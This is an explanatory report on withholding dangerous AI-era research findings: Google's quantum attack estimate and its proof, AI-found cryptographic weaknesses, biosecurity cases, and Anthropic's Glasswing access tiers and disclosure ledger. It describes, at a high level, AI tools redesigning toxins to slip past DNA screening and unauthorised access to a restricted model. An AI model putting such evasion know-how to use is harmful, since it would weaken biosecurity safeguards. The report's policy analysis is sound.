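*Elliptic-curve cryptography* is a kind of public-key cryptography that protects many web connections and most cryptocurrencies. A large enough quantum computer could break it, but nobody has built one. On 31 March 2026, *Safeguarding cryptocurrency by disclosing quantum vulnerabilities responsibly* (Babbush and Neven, 2026) announced an estimate that fewer than 500,000 physical qubits, the basic units of quantum hardware, could break it in a few minutes. That is about a twentieth as many qubits as researchers had previously thought necessary.

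Their team, Google Quantum AI, had reduced the computing resources needed by designing better *circuits*, the sequences of operations that the machine would carry out. Google spoke to the US government, then published its estimates and withheld the circuits. The circuits were a design, not an AI model, but the case is relevant because Google was trying to give defenders a result they could check and plan around without giving attackers the method behind it.

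*Securing Elliptic Curve Cryptocurrencies against Quantum Vulnerabilities* (2026) defends this as a form of coordinated disclosure for a flaw that is hard to fix. But Google could not simply ask people to trust its numbers. Babbush and Neven point out that a cryptocurrency's value depends partly on public confidence, so an unsupported claim that it will soon be breakable can do damage even if false.

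Google used a *zero-knowledge proof*, which convinces someone that a statement is true without revealing anything else. For example, Ana might want to convince Ben, who is colour-blind, that one of two balls is red and the other green. Ben hides the balls behind his back, either swaps them or doesn't, and shows them again. Ana tells him whether he swapped them. If the balls were the same colour, she could only guess, and her chance of being right 20 times in a row would be about one in a million. After 20 correct answers, Ben can be confident that the balls differ, but he still doesn't know which is red.

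Google's proof needed no such exchange. Software ran a test on the hidden circuits and produced a certificate that anyone could check. The certificate supported only the claim that the team had a circuit of a stated size that gave the right answer on most inputs for one step of the attack. The attack repeats this step many times, so the circuit's size largely determines how much computation the whole attack needs. The proof did not establish that anyone could build the quantum computer, or that it would run as fast as Google assumed. Readers had to rely on the paper's ordinary arguments about hardware for those parts of the estimate.

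Cryptographers disagreed about how much the proof was worth. Symbolic Software (2026), a cryptography consultancy, called the approach reasonable for a disclosure problem with no good precedent. In the mailing-list discussion *Improved quantum attack on ECDSA from Google?*, Ivezic (2026) said it was arguably stronger than ordinary peer review for this kind of claim.

That view became harder to defend about two weeks later, when Trail of Bits published *We beat Google's zero-knowledge proof of quantum cryptanalysis* (2026). It describes how the security firm used bugs in Google's code to produce a false proof that passed the check. The false proof appeared to show a circuit needing 8.3 million operations, compared with 17 million for Google's. Google fixed the code, and its scientific claims were unaffected. Outsiders were able to find the bugs because Google had published the checking code.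 This openness made the proof safer, but the code still needed to be reviewed.

The circuits did not stay exclusive for long either. On 1 June, two months after the announcement, André Schrottenloher of the French research institute Inria published a way to build circuits with similar costs, including one important cost that was slightly lower than Google's. Gidney, who had found the main improvement at Google, had expected something like this. *The French have the Quantum Circuits* (Gidney, 2026) explains that the team had already published a key technique in a paper about a different problem, so anyone who read the earlier papers could work out how to build similar circuits, as Schrottenloher did.

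Gidney now thinks researchers should simply publish such work. Announcing a hidden solution attracts people to the problem, and Google's paper directly led to a public competition to design better circuits. Knowing that a solution exists also makes it easier to find. And once quantum computers exist, criminals would learn from an announcement whom to threaten for the secret.

The dates seem to support Gidney. The improvement stayed secret for roughly ten months before the announcement but only two months after it. However, the paper with the key technique came out just four months before the announcement, so rivals lacked that technique for most of the ten months. It is unclear how much the announcement sped up the rediscovery. Either way, two months is very short compared with the time needed to migrate to new cryptography, which Google's own timetable extends to 2029.

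### What AI models found in 2026

AI developers made four main disclosures about cryptography in the second half of 2026. They released much more about the first three than about the last.

| Month | Result | Who heard first | What was public | What was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July | A proposed signature method, HAWK, is weaker than believed | HAWK's designers, the US government and industry partners | Full paper and working demonstration | The model |
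| July | A faster attack on a weakened form of AES, a standard cipher | The US government and industry partners | Full paper and a record of the model's reasoning | The model |
| November | A theoretical weakness in some methods meant to resist quantum computers | Outside cryptographers and the US government | Full papers | The models |
| December | Weaknesses in some cryptography now in use | The US government | The fact that the weaknesses exist | The models, the methods and the names of the affected systems |

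HAWK is a candidate for a future standard in *post-quantum cryptography*, which runs on ordinary computers but should resist attacks by quantum ones. Experts had reviewed it for two years. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses* reports that Mythos Preview took about 60 hours and roughly $100,000 to find that HAWK's keys gave about half the protection its designers expected. Doubling the size of the keys would restore the protection but remove much of the reason for choosing HAWK. Anthropic told the designers in June and published the finding in July. HAWK was not yet in use, so nobody had to migrate.

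The AES result was further from having practical consequences. The attack applied to a seven-round version of AES, while the shortest real version has ten rounds, and even against seven rounds it would be hopelessly impractical. In *Some notes about Anthropic’s new results* (Cryptography Engineering, 2026), the cryptographer Matthew Green calls the AES result a small increment, but thinks the HAWK result will very likely keep HAWK from becoming a standard.

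Checking results was harder than finding them, as it had been with software flaws. Mythos Preview found the AES attack in about a week, but two Anthropic researchers needed nearly a month to become confident in it. By contrast, anyone could check the HAWK result by running the demonstration. Green warns that models are much better at producing results that look real than ones that are. Anthropic also held back details of attacks on weakened versions of several other ciphers, at least partly because it had not finished studying them. A developer may therefore withhold a finding because nobody has checked it rather than because it is dangerous.

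Anthropic published some of Mythos Preview's reasoning on AES, along with the researchers' short instructions to the model. One example of its reasoning is too little to train a rival model on, but the instructions may have been more informative. They mostly encouraged the model to keep trying, and no expert in the relevant field directed either project. A company with a strong general model could conclude from this that it had a good chance of finding similar results.

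In November, Anthropic turned to cryptographic methods based on *lattices*, regular grids of points in many dimensions. Two of the main post-quantum standards, ML-KEM and ML-DSA, use lattices with extra structure that makes them more efficient. Otto (2026) reports in *Anthropic's quantum research is a reason to pay attention* that Anthropic used unreleased Claude models to find a theoretical quantum attack on this kind of lattice. The company gave the results to several outside cryptographers on 16 November and published them two weeks later.

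Those two weeks let the cryptographers publish CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic's Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026) on the same day as the results. The group found that the new attack would take vastly more computation than the best known attacks, which are already far from feasible. It was concerned, however, that larger versions of lattice methods might gain less security than people had assumed, and that others might improve the attack. The group still advised organisations to continue moving to the new standards, because a quantum computer could break the old methods with far less effort.

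Anthropic also reported that its models had found no better attack using ordinary computers on any mainstream lattice method, and no better quantum attack on lattice methods without the extra structure. CIRG counted the lack of a better quantum attack as meaningful evidence that methods without that structure are safe. Unlike a proof, such evidence is hard for outsiders to check without the model, because they cannot tell how thorough a failed search was. CIRG therefore asked AI companies to report what they tried, which systems withstood attack and how much effort they spent on each.

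Even a result in pure mathematics can affect encryption. CIRG mentions separate attacks on structured lattices that use OpenAI's refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a conjecture about how long certain problems take to solve. A developer that plans to publish harmless proofs and withhold dangerous ones may not always be able to tell them apart.

### Weaknesses without details

In July, Anthropic asked what researchers should do if a model found a weakness that mattered immediately to systems in use. A milder version of that problem arose on 2 December, when US security agencies announced that AI companies had told them about discoveries affecting some current cryptography. *Feds* (Matishak and Martin, 2026) quotes the agencies as saying that these did "not present an immediate and widespread threat". The NSA urged operators of the government's most sensitive networks to move to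 post-quantum methods faster.

Three days later, Anthropic (2026) published a joint statement with OpenAI. While testing unreleased models, researchers at the two companies had separately found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They had reported the weaknesses to the US government and consulted it about what to disclose. The weaknesses did not affect the post-quantum standards and were unrelated to the lattice papers. The companies did not name the affected systems or publish their methods.

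This gives outsiders little to check, but they can still act on it because a replacement already exists. Work on post-quantum standards began around 2016 because of the threat from quantum computers. The new methods rely on different mathematics, so an organisation that adopts them also avoids the newly found weaknesses. Unlike Larder's patch, which shows attackers where the flaw is, moving to a post-quantum method reveals nothing about what is wrong with the old one. In this respect, withholding the details works better for a weak algorithm than for faulty code. It would work much less well without a replacement ready, because designers would need to understand the weakness to avoid repeating it.

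Withholding the details also caused confusion. *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’* (Johnson, 2026) describes online speculation that someone had broken RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography and that banks were days or weeks from disaster. Experts quoted in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* (Geller, 2026) saw no evidence of that but could not rule out a weakness they had not seen. Organisations also lack information that would help them decide which systems to move first. The NSA told operators of the sensitive networks to remove several older methods, without saying whether the companies had weakened any of them.

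It is also unclear how long the details will stay secret. A US executive order gives agencies until 2030 to replace the methods that protect keys in their most important systems, until 2031 to replace digital signatures there, and until 2035 to finish everything else. If others had a 50% chance each year of finding the weaknesses, the chance that the weaknesses would stay secret for four years would be about 6%. At 5.7% a year, RAND's old estimate for software flaws, that chance would be about 79%. Nobody knows the real rate. Two companies made discoveries of this kind within months of each other, which suggests the rate is not very low, but they have not said whether they found exactly the same weaknesses.

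The companies do not seem to be relying on the secret lasting long. They noted that laboratories outside the United States are also doing this research, and moved their own migration deadline from several years away to the first half of 2027. Johnson (2026), in *NIST mulls more ‘aggressive’ timeline on PQC migration*, reports that the US standards institute is considering retiring older methods sooner, and that Google's Chrome will stop trusting one older type of certificate.

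Even a fast migration cannot protect messages that somebody has already copied. The NSA warns that adversaries are collecting encrypted data now to read once they can decrypt it. If someone recorded the hospital's scans on their way to a clinic in 2026, replacing the encryption in 2027 would not protect those copies. They would stay private only as long as nobody holding them could break the old encryption.

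## Cases from biology

People can replace a weak encryption method, even if it takes years, but not the parts of the body that a virus or toxin attacks. The closest equivalent to a software patch may be a vaccine.

Delay achieves less in biology than in software. The details of a software flaw become much less dangerous once users install the fix. Details about a virus may stay dangerous for decades, so publishing them after 90 days may only postpone the harm by 90 days, and nobody can take them back. The same details may also be useful to medicine. Health officials could use a list of changes that help a virus spread to decide which strains to watch for, but a malicious group could use the same list to decide what to aim for. Most biological findings, such as a prediction about a gene involved in heart disease, pose no such problem.

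### The bird-flu papers

The best-known attempt to publish a biological result without its dangerous details involved research on H5N1 bird flu, not AI. In 2011 two teams, led by Ron Fouchier in Rotterdam and Yoshihiro Kawaoka in Wisconsin, reported that they had made the virus spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers use as stand-ins for people. Until then, scientists had not known whether the virus could evolve to spread this way among mammals.

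The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB), which advises the US government, recommended in December 2011 that the journals publish both papers without the details needed to repeat the work. Selected scientists would receive the full versions, according to National Geographic's *Why did a US advisory board reverse its stance*. The public would have learned that bird flu could become a pandemic threat without learning how to make it one.

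Scientific American's *Research on Highly Contagious Avian Flu Now Likely to Be Published* reports that *Nature* and *Science* agreed in principle to withhold the details, on condition that the US government set up a way to share them. The government had no such system ready by the end of March 2012, when the board met again and reversed its advice. The board voted unanimously to publish Kawaoka's revised paper in full, and by 12 to 6 to publish Fouchier's after further changes. Akst's *Publish H5N1 Papers, Says US Gov’t* reports that the government accepted this advice on 20 April. Both papers were published by the end of June.

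NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012) gives several reasons for the reversal. Most members had concluded that the revised papers would not directly help anyone misuse the research in the near future. They had also seen new evidence that knowing the mutations could improve the monitoring of flu in birds and people. And they feared that other countries would cooperate less on preparing for a pandemic if the United States seemed to be withholding health information. The six dissenters thought Fouchier's paper made misuse possible in the near future. They also doubted that the health benefits would come soon, because existing monitoring could not detect such a virus in time.

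Most of the board no longer thought the details dangerous enough to withhold, so redaction might have failed even if the government had built a good sharing system. But without such a system, the board could not recommend giving the details only to the people who needed them, many of whom worked in countries where the virus was circulating. The board called for a secure way to share sensitive results and noted that many of the obstacles were legal. It still advised Fouchier to leave out any further information that would let someone build a highly dangerous virus able to spread through the air between mammals.

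### AlphaMissense's table of answers

In September 2023, Google DeepMind (2023) released predictions from its AlphaMissense model but kept the trained model to itself. AlphaMissense predicts the effects of missense variants, single-letter changes in DNA that swap one building block of a protein for another. Most of these changes are harmless, but some cause disease. The release covered all 71 million possible missense variants in human DNA. The model classified 89% of them as likely harmful or likely harmless, while human experts had confirmed the effects of only about 0.1%.

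Doctors who find an unfamiliar variant in a child with an unexplained illness can look up AlphaMissense's prediction for it without using the model, but the prediction is only a clue. Across 25 proteins, AlphaMissense's rankings had an average correlation of nearly 0.5 with the effects measured in the laboratory, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no relationship. That was still better than any other method in DeepMind's comparison.

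DeepMind also published the code but, according to a copy of its documentation on ecosyste.ms, does not provide the trained weights. DeepMind said it withheld them to prevent potentially unsafe uses. The table covers only human proteins, whereas someone with the weights could run the model on proteins from other organisms, including viruses. Withholding the weights makes this more expensive but not impossible, because a group with enough data and computing power could train its own version from the published code.

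DeepMind seems to have kept the weights private for more than three years since then, and the predictions have become a routine reference. The European Bioinformatics Institute's *AlphaMissense data integrated into Ensembl, UniProt, DECIPHER and AlphaFold DB* describes how the institute added the predictions to databases that geneticists already use.

This worked because the main question has a limited number of answers, and DeepMind could calculate them all in advance. That quickly becomes harder with more complicated questions. A protein with 400 building blocks has 7,600 possible single swaps, since each block can change to any of 19 others. It has about 29 million possible pairs of swaps. A researcher who wants to know about a particular pair will probably not find it in any table and needs a model. (The 71 million predictions could also serve as training data for a rival, but the rival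 would mostly be learning to repeat answers that are already public.)

In September 2026, DeepMind released a much larger table, the AlphaGenome Atlas. It covers all of the roughly nine billion possible single-letter changes in a reference copy of the human genome, and Fortune (2026) reports an average of about 27,000 predictions for each. DeepMind had released the underlying model, AlphaGenome, the year before. A table of predictions is evidently worth publishing even when people can get the model, because it saves them the work and expense of running it.

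### Six months of AlphaFold 3 on a server

AlphaFold 3, which DeepMind announced in May 2024, predicts how proteins fit together with DNA, RNA and small molecules such as drugs. Nobody could list all those combinations in advance. Rather than release only findings, DeepMind gave the public limited access to the model through a server where people could submit their own questions for non-commercial use. According to The Decoder, each user could make ten predictions a day at first and 20 later. At the original limit, one user would have needed 100 days to make 1,000 predictions. Users also couldn't get predictions of how proteins interact with possible new drugs, which were among the results researchers most wanted.

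GEN reports that structural biologists complained within an hour of AlphaFold 3's publication that they could not test or reproduce the results, and more than 1,000 scientists signed a letter of protest. DeepMind soon promised to release the code within six months. It did so in November 2024 and also gave academics access to the weights, according to its sister company, Isomorphic Labs. AlphaMissense does not seem to have provoked a comparable reaction.

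By then, according to Best of AI's *AI protein-prediction tool AlphaFold3 is now open source* (2024), several companies had built open-source tools based on AlphaFold 3. They did not have DeepMind's code, but they had a published paper describing the method. DeepMind therefore kept the original model private behind a server for six months, but others could still build similar ones during that time.

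The case is weaker evidence about models that developers withhold for safety. Human Progress recounts that DeepMind at first said the server balanced researchers' access against commercial interests, because Isomorphic was using AlphaFold 3 to develop drugs. In Retraction Watch's *Nature earns ire over lack of code availability* (2024), *Nature*'s editor in chief, Magdalena Skipper, defended publication without the code and mentioned biosecurity among the factors the journal considers. But an opinion article published by the American Society for Biochemistry and Molecular Biology points out that DeepMind never gave biosecurity as a reason. A company that believed its model was dangerous might have resisted the protest for longer, but it would still have faced the same demand, and rivals could still have worked from its paper.

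### The Paraphrase Project

Many laboratories order DNA from specialised companies, which use software to compare orders with known dangerous sequences. According to Microsoft's *The Paraphrase Project*, Eric Horvitz, the company's chief scientific officer, began to worry in autumn 2023 that people could use open-source AI tools to redesign toxins so that the software would no longer recognise them.

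Horvitz tested this with Bruce Wittmann of Microsoft and David Baker of the University of Washington. The Tech (2025), MIT's student newspaper, reports that they sent redesigned sequences for one toxin to four DNA companies, and that nearly all the sequences passed screening. At a workshop that October, the biosecurity lead of the US National Security Council advised them not to distribute their paper.

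They did not publish for some time. A larger team, including people from the DNA industry and biosecurity groups, tested the screening software and worked on updates. *Toward AI-Resilient Screening of Nucleic Acid Synthesis Orders*, a preprint from December 2024, reports that some of the tools had not reliably detected redesigned sequences. After the updates, the tools caught an average of 97% of the sequences that seemed most likely to work by computer measures. The final paper, *Strengthening nucleic acid biosecurity screening against generative protein design tools*, by Wittmann, Alexanian and colleagues, appeared in *Science* on 2 October 2025, almost two years after the workshop.

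The public got the main result, the detection rates and advice on better screening. The researchers gave the sensitive data and code to the International Biosecurity and Biosafety Initiative for Science (IBBIS), an independent nonprofit based in Geneva. IBBIS sorts the material into tiers by how dangerous it could be. Other researchers who want access must say who they are and what they plan to do, and experts review each request. The US government had no such system ready for the bird-flu papers.

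Microsoft calls the project a "cybersecurity-style response", and its steps followed the same order as coordinated disclosure, but it took much longer than Anthropic's 30-day deadline for serious software flaws. There was less reason to hurry because ordinary people could have done nothing useful with an early public warning about DNA screening.

The fix was also easier to deliver than most software patches. The few suppliers of screening software could protect many orders by updating their tools, and no hospital had to install anything. But the fix doesn't cover orders that nobody screens, and the updated tools still missed about 3% of the test sequences on average. Screening also depends on recognising that a sequence resembles something already known to be dangerous. An expert quoted by the Science Media Centre thought a major challenge would be predicting which newly designed proteins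 could be dangerous.

Someone who finds a software flaw can usually publish everything within weeks of the patch. Wittmann and colleagues kept their sensitive material restricted after the fix, because a redesigned toxin might still be harmful even if the software now recognised it. *Experimental Evaluation of AI-Driven Protein Design Risks Using Safe Biological Proxies* notes that the original study tested nothing in a laboratory, so the severity of the weakness remains unclear. The "safe biological proxies" in its title are harmless proteins, which are safer to test.

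The design tools were already open source, so no developer could have prevented this problem by withholding a model. The researchers could control only their own findings. Restricting the data makes their work harder to repeat, but a skilled group could still repeat it from scratch with the same tools.

### What AI developers released in 2026

Anthropic and OpenAI published three notable sets of biological results between August and November 2026. None of them described anything obviously dangerous.

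| Month | Result | What was public | What was withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| August | Anthropic's models designed proteins that attach to chosen targets | Results, prompts and data | Mythos Preview, one of the two models used |
| September | Anthropic's agents found an unknown enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria | Announcement and preprint | Mythos 5, except for approved users |
| November | OpenAI's models designed proteins that attach to chosen targets | Announcement and preprint | An internal research model |

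A binder is a protein that attaches to a chosen target, and it can be a first step towards a drug. The August results give a rare comparison between a restricted model, Mythos Preview, and a public one, Opus 4.8. According to pharmaphorum's *Claude Science outperforms experts in protein binder task*, 26.7% of Mythos Preview's designs worked when it handled all 15 targets in one session, against 22.6% for Opus 4.8. The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders* reports that Opus 4.8 succeeded on one target, a protein involved in inflammation, where Mythos Preview failed. Withholding the stronger model therefore kept very little of this skill from the public. That may be acceptable for drug candidates, but it means that a model's restricted status is a poor guide to which biological skills are still scarce.

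For the September result, Anthropic gave agents running Mythos 5 a database of 1.9 billion clusters of related proteins and one instruction, to find new systems built around an enzyme that copies RNA into DNA. Constantin (2026) reports in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agents worked for 21.5 hours without human input and filed 19 reports for people to review. One agent noticed an odd pattern of repeats beside an enzyme's gene, resembling CRISPR, the bacterial defence system that scientists adapted into a gene-editing tool.

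Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) describes the discovery as autonomous, with only high-level direction from Anthropic's scientists. Laboratory tests confirmed that the repeats produce short pieces of RNA. Nobody yet knows what the system does, and Anthropic has not shown that the enzyme is active. Other biologists can continue the work without Mythos 5 by searching public DNA data for the same pattern and running their own experiments.

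Outside researchers might need access to the withheld model to settle who deserves credit for a finding. Mario Rodríguez Mestre, who did doctoral research at the University of Copenhagen, said that Anthropic's CRISPR-like discovery was "essentially the same finding" as unpublished work the Copenhagen team had shared with Claude. Hunt (2026), in *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, reports that Mestre did not allege deliberate copying and thought it more likely that people had guided the search more than Anthropic suggested. The Irish Times (2026), in *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?*, reports Anthropic's reply that it does not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biology team cannot read them.

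The agents may have rediscovered the pattern independently, as people rediscover software flaws, but outsiders cannot easily check how much help the agents had. Even an approved user who repeated the search would learn little if the current model had been exposed to reports of the discovery. The dispute could also make scientists more reluctant to discuss unpublished work with a model whose owner runs a competing laboratory.

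OpenAI's *GPT-6 models demonstrate intrinsic protein-design capabilities*, published on 24 November, describes general-purpose models that designed proteins without using specialised biology models to generate them. OpenAI did use specialised tools to choose which candidates to test. In laboratory tests of 322 small proteins, 35 attached to their intended targets, or about 11%, as oaoage's *OpenAI、GPT-6 でタンパク質の設計。結合を試した35件が狙いの標的に結合* (2026) reports. Of those 35, 18 were for one of the five targets and only one was for the hardest. Attaching to a target is only an early step, and OpenAI has not yet tested whether the proteins are safe or have a useful effect in the body.

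The designs sent to the laboratory came from GPT-6.2, which OpenAI had not released when it ran the tests but now offers to the public. An internal research model did best on most of the computer tests, and oaoage found no mention of plans to release it. Readers of the preprint therefore have both models' findings but can use only GPT-6.2. As with OpenAI's mathematics, the case provides little evidence about lasting restriction.

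### Rules for biological models and data

Developers now limit dangerous biological help mainly by controlling who can use which capabilities. OpenAI wrote in its safety documentation for GPT-5.6 that it could offer the models widely while reserving the most sensitive biological capabilities for trusted users. OpenAI's *GPT-Rosalind-6 System Card Addendum* (2026), which covers a specialised biology model, lists "trust-based access" among its safeguards. Anthropic's classifiers for Fable 5 serve a similar purpose.

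AlphaFold 3's licence lets universities, charities and public bodies use the weights but bars drug companies, even if their plans are harmless. This restriction protects Isomorphic's business and isn't based on how dangerous a use would be. None of these rules settles what a developer should do if its own restricted model produces a result like the one in the bird-flu papers.

Restrictions on data have mostly served purposes other than limiting what a model can learn. The AlphaGenome Atlas includes predictions for variants seen in UK Biobank and All of Us, two large collections of volunteers' health and genetic records. Both require researchers to apply for access to the detailed records, mainly to protect the volunteers' privacy. Some developers have begun to restrict data because of what a model might learn from it. The Arc Institute, a research nonprofit in California, excluded viruses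 that infect humans, other animals and plants from the training data for Evo 2, its 2025 model of DNA. Because it planned to publish the weights, it had to make that choice before releasing them.

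## Who decides what is released, and who can check

The Arc Institute had to decide about viral data only once, before it published Evo 2, but a developer that keeps its model has to make new decisions with each finding. To report a flaw in Larder, Anthropic must first choose to scan Larder rather than another library. It must then choose when to write to the volunteers, whether to warn anyone else and how much to publish afterwards. Outsiders have little say in these choices and see few of them.

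### Which software came first

Anthropic chose Glasswing's members largely by how much harm an attack on them could do. For most of the organisations that joined in June, Anthropic estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. Starting with companies like Microsoft, Apple and Google made sense by that test. Mosk notes that all twelve launch partners are headquartered in the United States and are among the largest makers of operating systems, browsers, cloud services and network equipment. Their patches protect customers everywhere, including in China.

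The hospital does not qualify under the same test, because an attack there would affect thousands of people, not 100 million. But its technicians are much less able than Microsoft's engineers to find flaws without help.

Anthropic excluded Chinese and Russian firms for a different reason. It did not offer its services in either country, and in September 2025, seven months before Glasswing, it extended the ban to companies majority-owned by entities in countries where it did not offer its services, wherever those companies operate. Mosk compares this to an export control imposed by a private company. The ban also hurts some people in other countries, since anyone with a Huawei router depends on a firm that could not use the model.

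Independent researchers had no access either, and many of them moved to other companies' code. Releasing only findings could help those without vetted access, because Anthropic can report a flaw to Huawei without letting it use the model. But Anthropic's own scanning has concentrated on open-source software, so it does little for the private code of firms outside the programme.

### Findings that partners had to keep to themselves

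Glasswing at first restricted the findings as well as the model, requiring partners to keep what they found inside the programme. An Anthropic spokesperson quoted in Computing's *Anthropic softens restrictions on Mythos vulnerability reporting* said the partners had asked for this. According to Quartz, they worried about exposing sensitive findings and about attracting attackers if people knew they were taking part. Read strictly, the terms could have stopped a large bank from warning a small one that ran the same faulty software.

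In May 2026 Anthropic changed the terms to let Project Glasswing partners share Mythos findings outside the programme. Partners may now tell others, including other companies' security teams, industry bodies, regulators, open-source maintainers, journalists and the public (The Next Web, *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*). They must still follow the usual norms of coordinated disclosure.

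Josh Gottheimer, a Democratic congressman from New Jersey, wrote to Anthropic that no organisation should be "contractually restricted from warning others" about urgent risks. The letter probably did not cause Anthropic to change its terms, because Quartz reports that the company had begun telling partners about the new ones the week before. But others had already been pressing for wider sharing, and The Next Web reports that financial regulators were doing so in private.

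The new terms allow partners to share findings but do not require it, so a partner that would rather not admit to a flaw or help a competitor can still say nothing. Quartz reports that findings from US banks with access were reaching community and regional banks that had none. According to The Next Web, the Glasswing members still saw the findings first and now also decided which outsiders would hear about them.

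### Three tiers of access

In October Anthropic merged Glasswing with a scheme that had given approved security teams looser safeguards on its weaker models. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* (2026) sets out three tiers, all of which include Mythos models.

| Tier | Who can apply | Typical work | Limit on users | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Organisations and individuals | Responding to attacks, studying malware, confirming flaws | None by default | Two days |
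| Red Team Access | Organisations | Authorised simulated attacks, building exploits | 75 | Two weeks, but currently longer |
| Specialized Access | Organisations | Authorised attacks on critical systems such as power grids | 25 | None |

Glasswing's members move into the top tier. Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026) reports that Anthropic vets each organisation in that tier together with the US government. One of Larder's volunteers could now apply for the bottom tier with a paid account, a passport and a description of the work. Anthropic generally keeps records of what members do to look for misuse. It can narrow or withdraw access at its sole discretion if it sees a breach of its policies.

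The programme also lets other companies run a version of findings-only release. An approved security firm can use the model on a customer's systems as long as the firm's own staff review the results and the customer never queries the model or sees its raw output. The hospital could hire such a firm to search its private code, but it would have to pay and let the firm see its systems.

OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public in April with limits on hacking, whereas Anthropic first withheld its whole model from the public. Tech Newsday's *Anthropic expands Claude Mythos to 150 organizations across 15 countries* reports that OpenAI also gave a large group of partners the specialised GPT-5.5-Cyber. By October the two companies' arrangements looked much alike, with a guarded model for everyone and a less guarded one for approved users. In both cases, the company that sells the model also decides who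 is approved.

### Planned widening or drift

About 50 organisations could use Mythos Preview in April. Six months later, individuals could apply for its successors and hope for an answer in two days. A critic could say the company gradually gave up its restrictions because they were inconvenient.

Anthropic's earlier statements suggest that it planned much of the widening. In June it wrote that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need the most advanced tools, and that it intended to offer Mythos-level skills through the verification programme. In August it wrote in *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* that this access would follow. In October, Anthropic (2026) justified doing more by writing that Glasswing had not yet reduced cyber risk enough.

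The timing is harder to judge. GLM-5.3's weights had been public for over a month when the new tiers opened, so withholding Mythos from defenders protected less than it had in April. Anthropic also charges for access and had a competitor with a similar product. It could have been following a careful plan or giving way to pressure. The change to the confidentiality terms looks more like a response to pressure, since Anthropic had not announced it in advance, but in that case the pressure led to a better policy.

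Wider access also creates more ways for the developer to lose control of the model. Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026) reported on 21 April that a few members of a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since the day Anthropic announced it. According to Fortune (2026), one of them worked for an Anthropic contractor, and the group guessed the model's location from information hackers had taken from another company. Anthropic told Bloomberg that it was investigating a report of access through a supplier's systems.

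Bloomberg relied on documents and one unnamed person, who said the group had not used the model for hacking. The group used the model on someone else's servers, and nobody reported that the group had copied the weights, so Anthropic could still cut off its access. But the incident suggests that a list of approved partners does not include everyone who has access. Releasing only the findings would prevent access through partners, but not through the developer's own contractors.

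### Proving that a secret finding exists

Each hash that Anthropic publishes for an unpatched flaw is a *hash commitment*, because outsiders can later check the company's claim against it. In a toy version, suppose the flaw in Larder is on line 4,827, and the company wants to be able to prove in March that it knew this in January. In January it squares 4,827, which gives 23,299,929, and publishes only the middle four digits, 2999. In March, after the volunteers release a patch, it reveals the line number, and anyone can repeat the calculation. If the company claimed instead that the flaw was on line 4,828, the calculation would give 3095, which doesn't match the published digits.

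This rule is far too weak for real use because an attacker could try every line in Larder and list the few that give 2999, and the company could pick a different line from the same list. Anthropic uses SHA-3-512, a standard function for which nobody knows a practical way to find two documents with the same fingerprint. An attacker would have to reproduce the entire document exactly to test a guess.

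That document includes the project, a description of the flaw, its location, steps to reproduce it, and the severity ratings given by Claude and by the outside firm (Anthropic, 2026). Because the ratings are fixed in advance, Anthropic cannot later pretend that Claude's first judgement was better than it was. If the firm changes its rating, the published page shows both.

On 2 November, the ledger on Anthropic's dashboard had 7,349 such entries. An entry at first shows only the hash and a date. Once the maintainer has the report, the entry also shows the flaw's severity and whether there is a fix. The project's name appears only when the disclosure period ends. Until then, neither the hospital nor an attacker can learn from the ledger that Larder has a flaw.

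When Anthropic reveals an entry, a matching hash proves that the text has not changed since the hash was published, but not that the text is any older. The ledger's "date committed" comes from Anthropic's own records and can be earlier than the day the company computed the hash. Anyone who wants independent proof of the date needs a saved copy of the ledger.

A matching hash also does not show that the finding is correct or important, since a mistaken report can be hashed in the same way as a correct one. Google's zero-knowledge proof was meant to establish something about its circuits without revealing them, but a hash establishes nothing about a flaw until Anthropic reveals the text.

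The ledger also leaves out about 30,600 of the 37,966 candidates, because it covers only findings that Anthropic has reported or plans to report. The company could keep a flaw secret permanently by never posting a hash for it.

Most of the vulnerabilities Anthropic credits to Glasswing are not in the ledger. According to Claims Journal, partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July, and Anthropic's own scanning found 5,500 between April and October. Outsiders cannot check the partners' findings, which make up about 96% of the claimed total. The partner figure comes from a survey of some of the partners, and Anthropic thinks the true impact is at least five times higher. Cornelißen (2026) points out in *Glasswing* that flaws which partners such as Microsoft or Cisco find and quietly patch in their own software never appear in the ledger.

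### VulnCheck's audit of the ledger

Patrick Garrity, a researcher at VulnCheck, which sells vulnerability data, has been comparing Anthropic's claims with public records since April. In June, in *Observations on Anthropic’s Vulnerability Disclosure Ledger*, he complained about the ten overdue findings and the omission of CVE-2026-4747, the FreeBSD flaw that Anthropic had publicised when it announced Mythos Preview. The ledger also showed only 27 fixed flaws, while Anthropic's announcement mentioned 88 published advisories, and it did not explain how the severity ratings were assigned.

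Garrity wrote that the next 30 days would test whether Anthropic followed its own policy. Anthropic did not update the ledger until late August, about three months after launching it. Garrity then counted 202 fixed flaws (*The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, 2026).

In November, VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 217 patched flaws and called the result "a staggering failure". Anthropic's dashboard listed 629 on the same date. Cornelißen explains that both numbers are correct because Anthropic counts every reported flaw for which it knows the maintainers have released a fix, while VulnCheck counted only ledger entries marked "fixed".

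| Status in the ledger, 2 November | Entries |
|---|---|
| Reported to the maintainer but not marked fixed | 4,866 |
| Duplicate | 1,654 |
| Withdrawn | 419 |
| Marked fixed | 217 |
| Not yet reported | 193 |

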